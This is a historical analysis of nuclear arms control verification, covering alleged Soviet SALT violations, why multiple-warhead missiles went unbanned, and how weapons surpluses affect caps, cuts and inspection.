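The United States and the Soviet Union both took complaints about SALT I to the consultative commission. According to the official commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, every complaint the United States raised ended when either the Soviet Union stopped the activity or further information removed the American concern. Critics of the agreements were less satisfied, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new Soviet silos first among the alleged breaches of the freeze.

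American analysts noticed these silos in 1973, a year after the ban on starting new ICBM launchers. The Soviet government said they were underground control centres for launch crews. Satellites had detected the construction quickly, but it is hard to tell from above whether an unfinished silo will hold a missile or a control room. The United States asked questions and kept watching, and American officials came to accept the Soviet explanation only much later, as the work progressed.

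The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, was a clearer case. American satellites found the large radar under construction in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country, facing outward, but this one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with radars of its own. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar was a violation, and his government agreed to dismantle it.

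The most serious known breach came much later. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty banned. American intelligence later explained that Russia had disguised the programme by testing the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile one. Each test could look legal, and only the two together showed that Russia was developing a banned weapon.

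Baker calculates that the accusation came about five years after development began, and gives reasons for thinking this was soon enough. The missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing, which continued for about two more years. Five years after the first accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so the episode is evidence about satellites and other intelligence, not about inspections.

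### How good is the record?

Baker reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements: the American–Soviet and American–Russian limits, the test bans, and the treaties to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has no known major failures and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker systems did worse. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency originally concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared, and it missed secret ones in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran.

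This is encouraging, but a violation that a government hid successfully would not appear in the record. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, because a secret weapon does little to deter anyone and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors concealed. The strongest systems have also had less time to fail. They are the newest, partly because governments tightened the rules after earlier failures.

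The most dangerous way to violate the superpower treaties would have been to keep far more strategic weapons than the limits allowed, and neither side is widely thought to have tried it. Fear of detection may have deterred them, but some of the limits were close to what both sides already had or planned to build, so they may have had little reason to cheat. The largest gap in the evidence on these treaties is therefore how well inspectors would have coped with a determined effort to hide hundreds of missiles.

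Detecting a violation also does not guarantee a response. Perry warned in 1977 that a democracy would find it hard to react quickly to ambiguous evidence, for instance by paying for a major buildup. He added that a violator caught late might lose little, because a partly deployed weapon can still be useful for deterrence or threats.

The two clearest violations ended differently. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar, but not until six years after the United States discovered it, under a leader who wanted better relations and further agreements. Russia denied that its missile broke the INF Treaty and kept the missile. The United States could not force Russia to remove it, so it withdrew from the treaty in 2019, which freed both countries to deploy such missiles legally. Russia suspended New START openly in 2023, so there was nothing to detect. The United States responded by withholding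 its own data, and each side then knew less about the other's forces.

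## Why were multiple-warhead missiles not banned in time?

Satellites and radars could count silos and observe test flights, but they could not count the warheads on a missile in a silo. For a ban on multiple-warhead missiles to rely on them, the two governments had to agree before either had tested the missiles enough to trust them. The United States first flew one in August 1968 and began deploying them in mid-1970. In between, the Nixon administration avoided a ban because it wanted to keep its lead, and the Soviet Union might not have accepted a ban that left it permanently behind.

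### The arithmetic of a first strike

With ten warheads on each missile, an attacker needs only 200 missiles to aim two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. With one warhead on each, it needs 2,000 missiles, about twice as many ICBMs as either the United States or the Soviet Union had in 1969.

Analysts call the average number of enemy missiles that one attacking missile destroys the exchange ratio. Suppose each warhead has an independent probability *p* of destroying the silo it is aimed at, and each missile carries *n* warheads, aimed two to a silo. Then:

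exchange ratio = (*n* / 2) × [1 − (1 − *p*)²]

If *p* is 50 per cent, a missile with one warhead destroys 0.375 enemy missiles on average, so the attacker uses up its missiles much faster than it destroys the enemy's. A missile with three warheads destroys 1.125 on average, and one with ten destroys 3.75. Better accuracy raises *p* and makes all these figures worse for the defender. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, traces the argument to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon.

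The United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology, but the Soviet Union had larger missiles, which could eventually carry more warheads each. The new American ICBM, Minuteman III, could carry three warheads, and the Air Force planned to deploy about 500 of the missiles, according to Time's *Busload of Megatons*. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, could lift about seven times as much as a Minuteman. In June 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978. A force of 400 would then carry 3,200 warheads, more than three for every Minuteman silo.

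Potter objects that the exchange ratio leaves out submarines. Nearly 30 per cent of American launchers were at sea in 1969, and putting MIRVs on submarine missiles makes deterrence more stable because more warheads survive a first strike. The Soviet Union had less than 15 per cent of its strategic force at sea, so it had more reason to fear American MIRVs than the United States had to fear Soviet ones. Potter's objection is a good reason to treat MIRVs on submarines differently from MIRVs in silos, but it doesn't support putting them in silos, which he wanted to ban.

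### The case for building them

John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, defended the MIRV programme before a House subcommittee in the summer of 1969. The United States already had missiles whose warheads fell in a cluster on a single target. Foster feared that one large Soviet interceptor could destroy several of these warheads at once, and MIRVs would spread them out. He called the American MIRV stabilising because it would help the United States retaliate through Soviet defences, while its warheads were too small to threaten Soviet silos. But other Pentagon officials had spoken of making the new Poseidon submarine missile accurate enough to hit hardened targets, and several witnesses warned that Soviet planners would find this provocative.

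MIRVs were meant to cover more targets as well as to get past missile defences, and covering targets was probably the original reason. According to a censored official statement in a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), engineers first thought of MIRVs as a way to cover more targets with fewer missiles, and later found that they also worked against defences. When Nixon asked his advisers in June 1969 why MIRVs mattered, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered "Targets", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

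MIRVs were also cheap. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, later wrote that Congress was hostile to defence spending and that MIRVs were the only feasible answer to the Soviet buildup. Michael Krepon quotes him in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) and adds that the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year. This argument was stronger than Foster's because it did not depend on Soviet missile defences. It also explains why deployment continued after the ABM Treaty limited those defences to almost nothing.

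### The "point of no return"

By mid-1969, 113 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored resolutions calling for both countries to freeze the testing and deployment of MIRVs. The subcommittee heard 15 witnesses on the subject in July and August and reported on 9 October. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) sets out why a ban had a deadline:

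1. Each country could observe the other's flight tests from outside its territory.
2. Neither could tell how many warheads a deployed missile carried without inspectors who could look under its shielding.
3. Once one country had tested its MIRVs enough to rely on them, it could deploy them in secret. The other would have to assume that it was doing so, and respond.

Once testing was complete, a ban could therefore no longer be verified, even if neither side had deployed the missiles. The subcommittee called this the "point of no return" and found no firm evidence that either side had reached it. The Pentagon expected to finish its test programme in June 1970, about eight months later. Foster knew of nobody in American intelligence who thought the Soviet Union had finished testing even its simpler multiple warheads.

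Some witnesses doubted that the United States would detect every test. The Soviet Union might release only one warhead from a missile built for several, launch from deep inside its territory, or hide the warheads in clouds of chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. At the June meeting, Wheeler had suggested that the Soviets could also test the system on a shorter-range missile. If a MIRV released its warheads close together, observers might mistake it for an older multiple-warhead system, whose warheads fall in a cluster.

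Most witnesses therefore wanted to ban tests of all multiple warheads, including the older kind. Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, proposed further safeguards in March 1970. His memorandum *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), published by the National Security Archive, recommended that both sides announce their missile tests in advance and hold them on agreed ranges. A determined government might still have learned something from disguised tests, but its generals would have had to rely on a weapon they had never seen work as intended.

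The subcommittee urged the administration to give a MIRV freeze high priority in the coming arms talks. It did not endorse the resolutions, because it thought passing one might hinder the negotiators.

### From the first tests to the talks

President Johnson authorised the multiple-warhead (MIRV) programme in January 1965. Two years later, State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, which would have stopped the programme. The Joint Chiefs answered that any ban on MIRV tests would need on-site inspection, although there was evidence that satellites could monitor such a ban.

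The first MIRV test was on 16 August 1968, just as the Johnson administration was settling its position for the arms talks. The delegation had no instructions to propose a ban, but it had to refer any Soviet proposal for one to Washington. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the talks, later argued that Johnson would have been ready to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences. The invasion of Czechoslovakia on 20 August stopped the talks, so his readiness was never tested.

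By June 1969 the United States had made seven test flights of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the following year. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, had asked Nixon in April to propose an immediate moratorium on tests, and Kissinger had advised against it. Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American delegation, then proposed a plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences. Smith argued that both countries could already retaliate after a first strike, and that without Soviet missile defences the United States would have little need for MIRVs.

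Smith warned Nixon and his advisers that an agreement which left some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He said that in ten years both countries would be worse off with MIRVs. Nixon dismissed the plan as "a gimmick", but he asked Wheeler whether stopping tests for a year would bother him. Wheeler said that it would.

Nixon did not let Smith raise MIRVs when the talks opened in Helsinki in November. According to Kieninger, Smith thought the Soviet delegation did not mention them because it expected Congress and American public opinion to force the issue. The delegations met for five weeks without discussing MIRVs, while the American tests continued.

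### The proposals of April 1970

In March 1970 Spiers concluded that the United States had tested its MIRVs enough to deploy them with confidence without further flight tests. The Soviet Union had not, and he thought it might refuse a ban that stopped it from catching up. He called this a "negotiability problem rather than a verification problem", at least for the United States.

In April the two governments finally made formal proposals in Vienna:

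| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American proposal would have frozen the Soviet Union's disadvantage. The United States had done most of its tests and could have kept producing MIRVs and holding them ready in case the agreement collapsed, while the Soviet Union could not have developed a reliable MIRV. The Soviet Union would also have had to admit inspectors, which it had always refused to do at its missile bases. Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) lists further conditions, including the dismantling of early-warning radars and inspection of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, which the Pentagon feared might be turned against incoming warheads.

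The Soviet proposal had the opposite bias, because it would have stopped the American programme just before deployment while letting Soviet engineers test until they had caught up. The United States could not have checked from outside whether Soviet factories were making MIRVs or Soviet silos held them. By the House subcommittee's reasoning, Soviet testing would eventually have made the ban on deployment impossible to verify.

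The administration blamed Moscow for the failure. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), White House notes for that year's summit, describes the American plan as an attempt to limit the activities that were easiest to verify. That description fits the ban on tests, but it makes the demand for inspectors harder to explain. In June 1970 the president's own advisory committee on arms control, under the former diplomat John McCloy, reported that inspection would add very little confidence to a MIRV ban.

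Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the American proposal to satisfy Congress and fail in Moscow. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations", which supports this reading. Dobrynin remembered Kissinger teasing him that the Soviet counter-offer meant "banning something you don't have and we already do". The counter-offer was just as one-sided, but there is much less evidence about whether Moscow also meant it to fail.

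### After the American deployment

According to Potter, the first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in mid-1970. Kieninger puts deployment in 1971 or 1972, but in December 1970 McCloy's committee was already discussing how to pause it.

The committee thought a ban was still possible. In a letter to Nixon, published by the National Security Archive, McCloy pointed out that the Soviet delegation had said again on 13 November that it was interested in a ban. The delegation had never refused a test ban that included a ban on production and required no inspectors. Neither government had proposed combining the American ban on tests with the Soviet ban on production, which would have covered every stage. McCloy suggested that the United States pause its deployment and the Soviet Union pause its flight tests while they negotiated. Kissinger replied on 24 December that Soviet negotiators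 had been "extremely coy" and that he doubted they were serious.

McCloy believed that Soviet MIRV tests had probably begun and that only weeks or months remained to agree on a ban, but the Soviet Union did not start testing until the summer of 1973. The deadline therefore came at different times for the two countries. From 1970 the Soviet Union could no longer be sure that the United States was not deploying MIRVs. For another three years the United States could have checked that the Soviet Union was not developing them, but it had no offer that the Soviet Union would accept.

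By the spring of 1973, every agency in Washington wanted to limit Soviet MIRVs. In *SALT MIRV Limitations*, a memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger set out three choices: a freeze on all MIRVs, a ban on MIRVs for the heaviest missiles only, or a freeze on land-based MIRVs. Nixon chose the third, under which the United States would have stopped at 350 Minuteman missiles with MIRVs instead of the planned 550, and the Soviet Union would have had no ICBMs with MIRVs. In return, the Soviet Union could have kept its larger total number of missiles.

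Leonid Brezhnev rejected the idea in May. Kissinger later told the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Soviet deployment began in 1974, and that November the two governments agreed in Vladivostok on the ceiling of 1,320 MIRV systems each, which was higher than either side's existing force.

Potter argued that a ban was still possible. Armed forces keep testing missiles after deploying them because parts age and crews need evidence that the weapons still work. The US Air Force was planning about seven Minuteman III test flights a year. If both governments banned such flights for land-based missiles with MIRVs, Potter argued, commanders would gradually lose confidence in them and ask for single-warhead missiles instead. Other countries could monitor this ban from outside, as they could have monitored a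 ban on the first tests.

The proposal was a clever but slow answer to the verification problem. Potter conceded that a government that planned to target only cities could accept some loss of accuracy and keep its missiles. He also expected the armed services to resist giving up a working system. Later treaties show that some limits were still possible after the point of no return. Governments capped MIRVs by counting every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them, and under New START they let inspectors count warheads. But by then both sides had MIRVs in large numbers.

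### Could a ban have succeeded?

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that when the administration made its choice, he should have thought harder about what "a MIRVed world" would mean. Five years later he told senators that the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been better off without MIRVs. Krepon considers this regret less than candid because the consequences had been clear at the time. Kissinger himself had warned Nixon in July 1970 that Soviet MIRVs would eventually threaten American ICBMs.

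Kissinger gave a fuller defence in 1983, in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only new offensive programme Congress had funded, and that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. Podvig later showed that Soviet missiles took much longer to reach that accuracy than American analysts feared in the 1970s, so the administration's judgement was better than it looked at the time. Kissinger also claimed that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about discussing a ban, which is hard to reconcile with Nixon's refusal to let his delegation bring up the subject.

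Kissinger's former aide William Hyland called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the first SALT talks, and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defence, and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want MIRVs. It kept about 1,400 silos after 1972, including 580 weak ones from the 1960s, according to *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021). If few missiles were likely to survive an American attack, putting several warheads on each would strengthen the retaliation. A permanent ban would have denied the Soviet Union this benefit and left the United States with test data that the Soviet Union lacked. Soviet leaders had refused to freeze launcher numbers while they were behind, and they might well have refused a MIRV ban too.

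A ban had its best chance between August 1968 and the middle of 1969, when the United States had flown only a few tests and the Soviet Union would have had to accept only a small American lead in knowledge. A one-year pause in testing would have required little sacrifice and could have shown whether the Soviet Union was interested. Nixon considered a pause but did not pursue it, so it is unknown how the Soviet Union would have responded.

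### The comparison with missile defence

The same negotiators did limit missile defences. In March 1970 the Soviet Union had almost finished its system around Moscow, with 64 launchers. The United States planned 879 by the end of 1977, and Spiers estimated that the Soviet Union could have 2,100 by the end of the decade if nothing stopped it. The ABM Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors.

The two cases are good evidence that the time available for a verifiable limit depends on when a weapon stops being visible. They do not quite support the more obvious lesson that governments should limit a weapon before they deploy it. The Moscow system was nearly complete two years before the treaty, and the limit still worked, because a missile defence needs large radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. With MIRVs, the flight test was the last stage that outsiders could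 observe, so the deadline came before deployment.

The comparison with missile defences is much weaker evidence that earlier talks would have produced a MIRV ban, because the two weapons differed in other ways. Many experts doubted that missile defences would work, but even critics of MIRVs agreed that MIRVs would. According to Krepon's summary of Kissinger's memoirs, the Pentagon was "passionate" about MIRVs and lukewarm about defences. Neither country had a large lead in missile defence that an agreement would have made permanent. Any of these differences, rather than timing, might explain the outcome.

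An earlier start was also hard to arrange. In 1967, more than a year before the first MIRV flight test, the Joint Chiefs were already resisting a ban on tests. The Soviet Union would not discuss strategic weapons seriously until it had nearly caught up in missile launchers, and it did not agree to talks until June 1968, eight weeks before the first MIRV test.

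## Does a surplus of weapons make agreement easier or harder?

The superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence required, both when they agreed to a freeze in 1972 and when they failed to ban MIRVs. In theory, a surplus should make a cap easier to accept, because a country that can retaliate with a fraction of its missiles has little to fear if the other side hides a few. A surplus should help less with cuts, because removing weapons that hardly matter militarily brings little benefit, and governments may still care a great deal about the numbers.

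### Why a large force can tolerate some cheating

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued for the first effect in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American academic journal *Daedalus*. He wanted to resolve the old dispute over inspection. The Soviet Union wanted substantial disarmament before it admitted many inspectors, and Western governments wanted almost perfect inspection because they feared hidden missiles.

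Wiesner proposed that each side keep a protected missile force large enough to survive a surprise attack even if the other side had cheated. Its size would depend on how many missiles an opponent could hide, so "the better the inspection the smaller the deterrent force required". The two countries could start with perhaps 200 to 500 missiles each and modest inspection, then cut further as the inspectors gained access and proved reliable. This starting force was much smaller than the 1,710 missile launchers that the United States had in 1972, so Wiesner was not defending arsenals as large as those the superpowers went on to build.

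A simple calculation shows why the size of the permitted force matters. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If one country fires all 1,000 at the other's silos, 300 survive on average. If it has also hidden 200 warheads, it can aim a second one at 200 of the silos, each of which then has only a 9 per cent chance of surviving:

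800 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.09 = 258

Cheating reduces the surviving force from 300 to 258. If the treaty allows each side only 50 missiles, the same 200 hidden warheads let the attacker aim five warheads at every silo.

| Silos on each side | Hidden warheads | Warheads fired | Average number of silos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 258 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| 50 | 200 | 250 | 0.1 |

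In the last case, the chance that even one missile survives is only about 11 per cent. A hidden stock of 200 was a realistic worry in 1960. Wiesner reported that inspectors relying on physical measurements of past production might be wrong by 50 to 500 large weapons.

The calculation assumes that warheads succeed or fail independently, that the attacker knows where every silo is and has missiles for its hidden warheads, and that the defender does not fire before the attack arrives. It also assumes the attacker fires everything at once. If the attacker could first see which of the 1,000 silos had survived and then aim the 200 hidden warheads at those, only 160 silos would be left, but the defender might launch its missiles in the meantime.

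Mobile forces change the result more. If 20 of the 50 missiles are on submarines that the attacker cannot find, those 20 survive however many warheads the attacker has hidden. A country with a small arsenal can therefore tolerate more cheating if its missiles are at sea than if they are in silos. Mobile missiles on land have a similar advantage, but they are harder to count, so a treaty that allows them may leave more uncertainty about how many exist.

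The number of missiles a cheater would need also depends on their accuracy. In Wiesner's example, each side has 200 missiles in hardened silos, and half of all missiles land within a mile of their targets. An attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90 per cent chance of leaving the other side with ten or fewer, and Wiesner thought inspectors would easily notice a build-up on that scale. His figures imply that each missile has roughly an even chance of destroying a silo. If half of all missiles landed within half a mile instead, that chance would rise to about 94 per cent, and around 300 missiles would be enough. A cheater would then need to hide about 100 extra missiles instead of 800. Wiesner warned that such estimates depend heavily on accuracy, which is hard to measure and changes as missiles improve.

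In 1961 Wiesner drew his argument as a graph, which Krass calls the "Wiesner curve" in *Verification* (1985). As the number of permitted weapons falls, each side can accept less uncertainty and more inspection is needed. If the number fell to zero, the acceptable uncertainty would have to be almost zero too. The graph has no units, so it can't be used to work out how much inspection a particular limit needs.

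Other analysts had already considered very low limits. McRae, Lowry and Harrison (1958), in *Stability*, a classified American study of surprise attack, estimated that fewer than 100 Soviet missiles reaching their targets could destroy the United States beyond recovery. They wrote that limits low enough to remove that threat would require "almost impossible inspection and control procedures". Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, was more hopeful about a ban on making such missiles. He calculated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a major power, assuming that half failed to arrive. Building them in secret would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, which inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. But his calculation doesn't cover missiles that a government has already made and keeps back.

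### Stability without disarmament

In the same issue of Daedalus, the economist Thomas Schelling questioned whether arms control had to mean fewer weapons. He thought enemies shared an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, even if they did not trust each other. The number of weapons had little to do with whether a limit served that interest, so a government might reasonably negotiate for fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones.

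For example, each country could let the other build radar posts on its territory, so that both had better warning of an attack. They could ban tests of large weapons to stop either from learning how well its missiles would destroy hardened silos. They could also agree not to watch each other's railways too closely, if trains carried missiles that were safe only while hidden. Schelling pointed out that even without a formal agreement, the two sides already kept their bombers behind certain lines and, in 1960, had both stopped nuclear tests.

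Schelling also argued that large forces could make governments calmer about new weapons. He suggested that Americans were relatively complacent about the first Soviet satellite in 1957 because no single achievement could upset the balance. With few weapons on each side, cheating would bring a bigger advantage, so a new arms race might be more violent than the old one.

Information could also limit the size of the forces. Suppose each country feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If a country knows its rival has 400, it needs 200. If it knows only that the rival has between 400 and 1,000, it needs 500 to be sure. Schelling conceded that real forces are harder to compare, but the example shows why exchanging accurate figures might slow a race even without an agreed limit.

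His approach was hard to put into practice, as he acknowledged, because experts would disagree about whether a given weapon was stabilising, and the answer could change before negotiators finished a treaty. For example, a satellite that warns of an attack can also find targets for one. A narrow measure is also likely to favour one side, whereas a larger package gives negotiators more chances to balance gains and losses. The ABM Treaty came closest to what he had in mind, because it made retaliation more certain without removing any offensive missiles.

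### When inspection reveals too much

Wiesner's argument is about how much inspection an agreement needs, but a government also has to decide how much inspection it can safely allow. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) combines these questions in a mathematical model of two rival countries, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches it.

1. The watching country either offers a settlement of their dispute or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces.
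2. The other country decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to arm secretly. This costs it *k* and succeeds in any one round with probability *λ*.
3. If the attempt succeeds, the watching country finds out and has to offer better terms from then on. If it fails, the watching country detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when there are inspectors.
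4. Under an agreement, the watching country rewards restraint with better terms and withdraws them if it catches the other cheating.

Let *S* be what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* what the potential cheater would gain from arming successfully rather than being punished. If future rounds matter as much as the present one, an agreement can deter cheating when

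[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the largest reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected benefit of cheating. If *λ* is 10 per cent, *k* is 1, *S* is 8 and *G* is 50, monitors need at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting each failed attempt. If *G* is 25 instead, they need about a 10 per cent chance.

A surplus makes *G* smaller. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating would change the balance of power less. Their analysis of what deters a cheater agrees with Wiesner's analysis of what would survive an attack.

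The model also includes a trade-off between transparency and security. If inspectors learn too much, their government may do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, and the other country will refuse to let them in. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not enough to endanger the inspected country. If no level of monitoring does both, there is no agreement. If inspection revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a country was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

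Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, the first of which is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had ended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him and had placed intelligence agents in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi leaders discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. These recordings are good evidence because they show what worried the leaders when they refused to cooperate.

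The second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have exposed how poorly prepared its forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that France, which was relying on a British promise of protection, would stop believing in it.

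The Cold War evidence is more mixed. Coe and Vaynman argue that the American freeze proposal of 1964 failed because it needed inspectors, and that SALT I succeeded in 1972 because satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, but American officials grew more confident in them over the decade, so the explanation may be partly right. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missile launchers by 1972, and Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left it behind. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how much of the change was due to satellites and how much to the Soviet Union catching up.

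They also compare two rounds of talks on the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. The second round succeeded after the Americans narrowed the proposal and found ways to check missiles leaving a factory without exposing permitted designs. The American side of the talks fits the theory well. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that decision had as much to do with Gorbachev's politics as with the design of the inspections.

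### Do survivable forces make inspection safer?

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that large, survivable forces should ease the trade-off between transparency and security, though this is an inference from the model and they do not discuss the question. If a country could still retaliate after its enemy had learned the position of every silo, it would lose less by revealing those positions. It could then safely allow more monitoring, and its rival would need less monitoring because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

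Early Soviet objections fit this idea. According to a secret 1963 paper written for the American arms control agency and cited by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union's main worry was military. Inspectors might find targets and so improve American plans to destroy Soviet forces, which were then small and easy to attack.

Later events fit less well. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile bases in 1987, when, by Podvig's figures, fewer of its ICBMs could have survived an American attack than in 1979. A change of leadership explains the decision better than a safer arsenal does. Survivable missiles also do nothing to protect other secrets, such as how a country builds its aircraft. Submarines survive because nobody knows where they are, so inspectors who tracked them at sea would remove the protection that made inspection tolerable. Large survivable forces probably make it easier to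 reveal where silos are, but little else.

### Why cuts are harder than caps

McNamara estimated that 1,200 delivered one-megaton warheads would do almost as much damage to the Soviet Union as 1,600. A government could therefore make such a cut without weakening deterrence, but it could not promise its citizens much more safety. A leader who wanted the cut would still have to fight the armed services and the legislators who wanted the weapons.

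Negotiators found it easier to agree on ceilings that required neither side to give up much, such as the SALT I limit on Soviet submarines or the Vladivostok limit on MIRV systems. With so many weapons already in place, they could reach agreement without cutting most of them. These ceilings still had some value because they made the future more predictable and protected against a larger build-up.

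The prospect of talks can even lead governments to build more weapons. A bargaining chip is a programme that a government starts or continues at least partly to trade it away. Safeguard, the American missile defence system, was one. Kissinger could not justify its sites militarily, but he got a freeze on Soviet launchers as well as limits on missile defence, so the tactic may have worked. It also seems to have worked with the intermediate-range missiles that the United States deployed in Europe from 1983 and gave up under the INF Treaty in return for the destruction of a larger Soviet force.

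A rival will not make concessions to stop a weapons programme it expects to fail, so a government that wants a bargaining chip has to fund the programme and often build the weapon. By then the programme has supporters. In 1973 Kissinger backed a long-range cruise missile partly as something to trade, but the American armed services came to want it for its own sake. The rival may also respond with a programme of its own. Even a successful agreement can require a government to make concessions to its own military, as SALT I did.

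Differences between the two forces made cuts harder still. Under SALT I the Soviet Union had more missile launchers and the United States had more warheads. Equalizing launchers would have widened the American lead in warheads, and equalizing warheads would have allowed the Soviet Union still more launchers. The Jackson amendment showed that these gaps mattered, although they should have made little difference when both countries had enough surplus weapons to retaliate.

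Krass thinks Wiesner overlooked this kind of politics. Wiesner assumed that governments would judge a violation by its military effect, so ten hidden weapons would worry them much less if each side had 5,000 than if each had 50. By that reasoning, demands for verification should have become less strict as the arsenals grew after 1961, but Krass observes that they became stricter. Governments had come to believe that even a small advantage could be politically useful, or at least that the other side believed it. Wiesner had treated distrust as constant, whereas Krass suggests that fear and suspicion rise with the number of weapons and would fall during disarmament.

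Krass's criticism is persuasive about politics, but it goes too far in rejecting Wiesner's curve. The United States dropped its demand for inspectors between 1964 and 1972, while Soviet forces were growing quickly. Better satellites were a major reason, but the large forces on both sides also made small errors in the count less dangerous. The later treaties support each man in part. Inspection became much more intrusive when the superpowers began real reductions, as Wiesner expected. On paper, New START then allowed about a quarter as many warheads as START I, yet it had fewer kinds of inspection and no monitors outside missile factories. By that time relations had improved and both governments had years of experience with inspections, which fits Krass's view that cooperation can reduce the need for checks.

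A surplus also makes very deep cuts harder to verify later, even though it makes a high ceiling easy to verify. The more bomb material a country has made, the more of it inspectors may fail to trace. An error of 2 per cent in the material for 30,000 bombs would leave enough for 600 unaccounted for. That would matter little under a cap of several thousand weapons, but it would be decisive under a cap of 50.

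A surplus makes even a cap easier to agree on only if both sides have one. In 1964 only the United States did, and the freeze proposal failed. By 1972 both sides could retaliate, and they accepted a cap without inspectors. But having weapons to spare was not enough to make them give any up. They kept their surpluses for another fifteen years before agreeing to destroy any class of missile.

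## What did the treaties achieve, and why did they end?

The treaties of the 1970s held down the number of launchers, but by 1986 the United States had about twice as many strategic warheads as in 1972, and the Soviet Union about four times as many. Deep cuts came only after 1987, once Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and the rivalry was fading. The treaties did not cause that change, but they let each side check the other's cuts and helped keep the cuts in place when relations worsened again. The United States then left two of the agreements, Russia suspended a third, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited either arsenal.

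### Launchers and warheads after 1972

In 1972 the United States had 1,710 launchers for strategic missiles, and CIA analysts counted about 2,170 on the Soviet side. By September 1990, according to the data that the two governments exchanged for START I, the totals were 1,672 and 2,338. Warheads followed a very different course:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Basis of the count |
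|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 | American estimates of missile and bomber weapons |
| September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 | START I counting rules |
| December 2001 | about 5,950 | about 5,520 | START I counting rules |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 | New START counting rules |

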